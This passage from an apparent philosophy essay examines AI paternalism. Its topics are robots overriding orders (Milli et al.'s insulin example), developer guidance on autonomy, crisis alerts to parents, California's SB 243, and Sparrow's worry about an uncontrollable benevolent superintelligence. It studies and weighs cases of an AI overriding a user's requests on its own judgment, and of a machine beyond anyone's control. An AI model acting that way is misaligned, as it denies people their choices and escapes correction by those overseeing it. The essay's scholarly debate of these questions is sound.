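where *Q*(*a*) is how good the action is by her own preferences and *β* measures how erratic she is. When *β* is close to zero she nearly always orders the best action, and when it is very large her orders are almost random.

Suppose Ana has accepted treatment and takes 5 units of insulin every evening. One night, half asleep, she tells the robot to give her 50. A robot that always obeys could kill her, but one that has learned from her earlier orders can work out that 50 is a slip. Milli and colleagues prove that if a person isn't perfectly rational, a robot that correctly infers her preferences from her orders and acts on its best estimate will do better on average than one that always obeys. If she is perfectly rational, the best robot always obeys. The more erratic she is, the more the robot can eventually gain for her, though it also learns more slowly from her orders.

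Correcting the slip is at most soft paternalism, and the result doesn't extend easily to overriding her considered refusal. The proof measures success by Ana's own preferences, so it doesn't cover a robot that replaces them with a doctor's idea of her good. Unlike the accuracy test, the model gives no weight to what she loses by being overridden. The robot also can't ask her whether she meant 50, which would be the obvious thing to do in practice.

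The proof also assumes that the robot's model of the person is correct. Milli and colleagues simulated robots whose models left out some of the features of actions that the person cared about. These robots disobeyed more often than they should have, and sometimes did worse than if they had always obeyed.

An example adapted from one of their proofs shows why. Ana can have no treatment, one injection a day or full treatment. The robot represents each option only by its effects on her blood sugar and life expectancy, and scores the options (−1, −1), (0, 0) and (1, 1). Ana asks for one injection a day because it leaves her evenings free. However the robot weighs blood sugar against life expectancy, either no treatment or full treatment scores at least as high as one injection, so it never has a reason to prefer what she asked for. It has no way to represent a free evening, so it can only treat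 her sensible request as an error.

Robots that considered too many features made a safer mistake, obeying more than they needed to but still doing better than blind obedience. Milli and colleagues therefore recommend giving a robot a model with too many features rather than too few. They also suggest a trial period in which the robot obeys every order while checking whether its model can explain them. If the model repeatedly can't explain a person's first order, it is probably missing something, and the robot should go on obeying. With a trial of ten orders, robots with missing features did better than they had without one, and robots with good models lost nothing in the long run. Milli and colleagues conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to follow orders, but should lean towards obedience for now.

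That is sensible advice for Ana's robot, because a robot with a poor model will judge people irrational when they refuse treatment for reasons their carers haven't thought of.

### What developers tell their models to do

Companies that make language models publish documents about how the models should behave. In the constitution it published in January 2026, Anthropic tells its model Claude to respect people's right to make decisions about their own lives. It wants Claude to consider users' long-term wellbeing as well as their immediate wishes, and it considers paternalism and moralising disrespectful. If someone wants help with a legal activity that endangers only themselves, Claude should weigh their welfare against their autonomy and generally favour autonomy.

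Users can have Claude stop suggesting professional help when they talk about personal problems, as long as there are no signs of danger. Claude should always give basic safety information when someone's life is at risk, even if the business using it in a product has told it to stick to other subjects. If Ana asked what to expect without insulin, Claude would have reason to answer her frankly and to tell her when to call an ambulance.

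OpenAI gives similar guidance in the 2025 editions of its Model Spec. Its models should point out long-term consequences that a user may have missed, without lecturing, and should generally respect the user's stated goals. If a user seems to be in imminent danger, the model should urge caution and make suggestions, but should not act outside the conversation. In December 2025, OpenAI added principles for users under 18 that put safety first even when it conflicts with other aims.

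Both companies rely mostly on the user's permission. Someone who asks for advice has invited it, and can ignore it or close the window. When a model declines to help, the company relies on its right to decide what its product will do, much as Rob had a right to his car keys. But Groll thought Rob could still wrong Fatima by hiding the keys solely for her good. A user can make the same complaint about a model that withholds legal information only because it might be bad for her. Favouring autonomy in such cases leaves fewer users with that complaint.

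These documents describe how the companies want their models to behave, but a model may not always behave that way. They also leave the model to judge how to weigh welfare against autonomy, so nobody can apply them to Ana's case the way we applied EthEl's rule.

### Alerts to parents and chosen contacts

OpenAI tells its models not to act outside the conversation, but the company itself does. In September 2025 it introduced parental controls for ChatGPT, which let a parent and a teenager link their accounts if both agree. If automated systems detect signs that the teenager may be thinking of self-harm, trained staff review the case and can alert the parent by email, text message or phone notification, without sending the conversation. The teenager can unlink the accounts, but OpenAI then tells the parent.

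The parent's role is the main justification for the alert, which explains why it goes to a mother and not to a teacher or an older cousin. The teenager's agreement to link the accounts adds some permission, but this is weaker support if he agreed only because his parents would not otherwise let him have the account. The parent's role is a poor justification if he is afraid of that parent. In February 2026, Meta, which owns Instagram, announced a related alert for parents who supervise a teenager's account. It is sent when the teenager repeatedly searches for terms related to suicide or self-harm.

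OpenAI treats adults differently. In August 2025 it said that its staff might refer threats against other people to the police, but that it was not referring cases of self-harm, to respect users' privacy. This is close to Mill's distinction between harm to others and harm to oneself. In 2026 it added an option for adults to name a trusted contact, who has to accept the role. If automated systems and then human reviewers find a serious risk of self-harm, OpenAI can tell the contact that there is cause for concern.

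This relies on the user's advance permission. If Ana named her sister, her permission would cover telling her sister, but not what her sister did after arriving. Companion robots for older people raise the same issue. ElliQ, for example, can track its owner's medicines and notify a caregiver if the owner feels unwell, but the notification doesn't give the caregiver any new power over the owner.

Anthropic's consumer app does less. When a classifier detects that a user may be in crisis, the app shows a banner with helpline details, which almost anyone has standing to offer, and does not notify anyone else.

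Alerts also go wrong in ways that banners don't. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15 per cent of users active in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Suppose a detector catches 90 per cent of these users and wrongly flags 1 per cent of everyone else. Out of 10,000 users, it would correctly flag about 14 and wrongly flag about 100, so without human review about seven of every eight alerts would be mistakes. Some parents would confront a teenager who had been writing a short story. Human review reduces such mistakes but requires strangers to read private conversations.

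### What California requires

California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, regulates companion chatbots, meaning AI systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations. Lawmakers excluded customer-service bots and some simpler devices. Under the law, a company that operates such a chatbot must:

- tell users that they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person might think otherwise;
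- have a procedure for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, which includes referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service, and publish it;
- remind users it knows to be minors, at least every three hours by default, to take a break and that the chatbot isn't human;
- take reasonable steps to keep the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images for minors or telling them to engage in sexual conduct.

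From July 2027, companies must also report each year how many crisis referrals they have made, without identifying anyone.

The state's standing comes from its authority to regulate businesses, and California's law places duties on companies rather than users. An adult who tells a chatbot that she wants to die will see a helpline number whether or not she wants one, but the law doesn't require her to call it or the company to tell her family. The law is a general rule made by an elected legislature, but a chatbot that applies it singles out one user's messages as signs of danger, which may insult her more than the rule itself does.

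SB 243 also lets people sue a company if they are injured because it broke the law. They can seek an order to stop the violation, and actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. Users can therefore sue when a company does too little, but a user whose chatbot interrupts a conversation about her late husband to offer a helpline has no comparable remedy. Companies that expect to be sued only for failing to intervene have a reason to intervene too often.

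### One intervention, several interveners

Dworkin's conditions describe one intervener with one set of beliefs and motives. When a robot reports Ana to the nurse, several parties have contributed. A developer made the robot, perhaps to win a hospital contract. The hospital bought it to save on night visits. A doctor worried about Ana switched on the reporting. The robot sent the message and, on most accounts, had no motive.

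In *Paternalism by and towards Groups*, Grill (2018) gives an example in which A raises money for a wall, B designs it and C builds it, and the wall stops D from foolishly balancing on the edge of a cliff. A may have promised to help, and C may only want to be paid. If an act is paternalistic only when concern for the target is everyone's sole motive, C's interest in his wages means building the wall wasn't paternalistic. If one benevolent motive is enough, a single kind-hearted member makes the whole project paternalistic. Neither answer is attractive, and Grill notes that philosophers have not worked out how to combine the motives of a group.

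He thinks the problem becomes easier if we ask which combinations of a reason and an act are paternalistic, rather than whether the act alone is. The doctor's reason for having Ana reported is then paternalistic and the developer's isn't. The same approach separates a company's motives from its justifications. A company might add crisis alerts because it fears lawsuits, but defend them by pointing to users' safety. Its justification would be paternalistic although its motive was not. This matters to a user who wants to object, because "you don't know what is good for me" is an answer to the justification but not to the fear of being sued.

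Grill also suggests that some contributors may not interfere at all. Perhaps A only gave money and C only followed orders, so that only the group as a whole interferes. A developer could then deny interfering because it only sold a general-purpose machine, and a hospital because it didn't choose what the robot would do that night. Hooker and Kim instead treat the human programmer as the agent, who may give a machine only rules that a person could ethically adopt. That works well for EthEl, whose rule fits in a sentence. It is harder to apply to a language model, because its developers train it on enormous numbers of examples and may never have written or foreseen the rule behind a particular action.

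To find out who was entitled to act, we can follow the permission along the chain, since people's reasons don't settle this. The hospital may use a robot to remind Ana about insulin because she has agreed to be its patient and its nurses may remind her. It can't authorise the robot to inject her against her will, because it has no such power to pass on. The developer can't supply that power either, since it has no relationship with Ana. Building a machine to do something to her doesn't create a permission that no human in the chain has.

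Responsibility shouldn't depend on that chain in the same way. Ana needs one party that will hear her complaint, explain what happened, stop it from happening again and compensate her if necessary. The hospital is the natural choice because it brought the robot into her home and can switch it off. If the robot was faulty, the hospital can pursue the developer afterwards. For a chatbot on a teenager's phone, where no institution plays the hospital's role, SB 243 puts the duties on whoever operates the service, which is often also the company that built the model.

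### Benevolent masters

These arrangements assume that people can still stop the machine. The Australian philosopher Robert Sparrow considers what would happen if they couldn't. In *Friendly AI Will Still Be Our Master* (2023), he argues that a superintelligent machine would make people unfree even if it always treated them well.

Sparrow relies on the republican theory of freedom that Philip Pettit defends, which holds that a person is unfree if another agent has the power to interfere in her choices as it pleases, whether or not it ever does. A slave with a kind master may live almost as he likes, but only because the master allows it. Sparrow compares people living under a benevolent superintelligence to pets with kind owners. He concludes that making such a machine friendly would not solve the problem, and that anyone who thinks research may lead to one should reconsider whether to do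 that research.

This objection applies before a robot overrides anyone. A robot that could open Ana's medicine cabinet and inject her, but chose not to, would already have power over her. Better judgement or affection on the robot's part wouldn't change that. If Sparrow is right, Iru was a threat to Ana's freedom from the moment of arriving in town.

One reply is that power need not dominate people who control it. In Pettit's example, you give a friend the key to your drinks cupboard and tell him to return it only at a day's notice. When you ask for it that evening and he refuses, he isn't your master, because he is acting on terms that you set and can change. A robot that Ana could switch off, or that a tribunal could restrain, might be in the friend's position as long as those controls worked. But Sparrow is worried about machines so capable that nobody could control them.

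Another reply is that a machine can't be a master if it has no will of its own. A river can flood Ana's house, but it doesn't dominate her. Sparrow's superintelligence would presumably have goals, so the comparison with a river may not apply to it. The comparison fits present systems better, but the companies that control them may still dominate people. A company can change how its model treats hundreds of millions of people with a single update, and they can do little about it except leave. London and Heidari (2023), in *Beneficent Intelligence*, list domination and unjustified paternalism as separate ways in which an AI system can fail people, so a system can avoid one and still involve the other.

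Someone could also accept that a superintelligence would dominate us and think the benefits justify it. If it could cure most diseases, many people who would otherwise die young might prefer life under a kind master. Sparrow's argument shows that they would be giving up something the machine's kindness could not replace, but not that nobody could reasonably give it up. However, people who refused would have to live under the machine too, and those who wanted it have no obvious standing to accept it for them.

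### Who may define flourishing

In *Positive Alignment* (2026), Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and several universities argue that work on AI has concentrated too much on preventing bad outcomes. They compare this to psychology before the 1990s, which studied illness far more than happiness. A system can follow every rule and still flatter its users, waste their time or leave them more dependent. They propose building systems that also actively help people flourish.

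Laukkonen and colleagues acknowledge that designing a system to improve people's lives invites paternalism. Such a system needs some idea of what a good life is, and its designers could push users towards their own idea while calling it kindness. The researchers answer that flourishing must be "user-authored." They distinguish consented guidance, in which people authorise a system to help them live up to their own higher goals, from technocratic imposition, in which somebody else sets the goals. People who want a system that only follows instructions should be able to have one.

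The distinction gives the right answer in simple cases. If Ana asks an assistant to nag her about her insulin, its nagging is guidance. If the company decides that all diabetics need nagging, it is imposition. London and Heidari similarly hold that a system assists someone only if it helps her advance the plans and projects that matter to her. They also think that people are entitled to a basic minimum of abilities in each area of life, which could conflict with the first idea. Ana's plan is to live without treatment, and it will soon cost her most of those abilities. A system designed to keep her at that minimum, rather than to make it available to her, would have a reason to override her.

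Consent is also harder to interpret once a system has been influencing someone for a while. Formosa argues that social robots can support people's autonomy by helping them achieve more valuable ends, choose more authentically and govern themselves better. They can also undermine each of these, make people's autonomy more vulnerable, or disrespect it. Suppose Ana authorises an assistant to help her live well, and after a year of its gentle encouragement she wants to resume treatment. She may have rediscovered what she cared about all along, or the assistant may have worn her down. Her consent to the new goal can't show which happened, because the assistant helped to produce it. That consent would be easier to trust if she had known what the assistant was trying to do, could have turned it off, and had people to talk to who weren't using the same assistant.

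Laukkonen and colleagues want many legitimate centres of oversight rather than one company or government that decides for everyone. They would let both individual users and communities choose what a system aims at. This protects a village from having people in California define a good life for it. But the village could still choose an assistant that discourages a woman who lives there from seeing a doctor. The village consented to the assistant and she didn't, so by the paper's own distinction, its guidance is an imposition on her.
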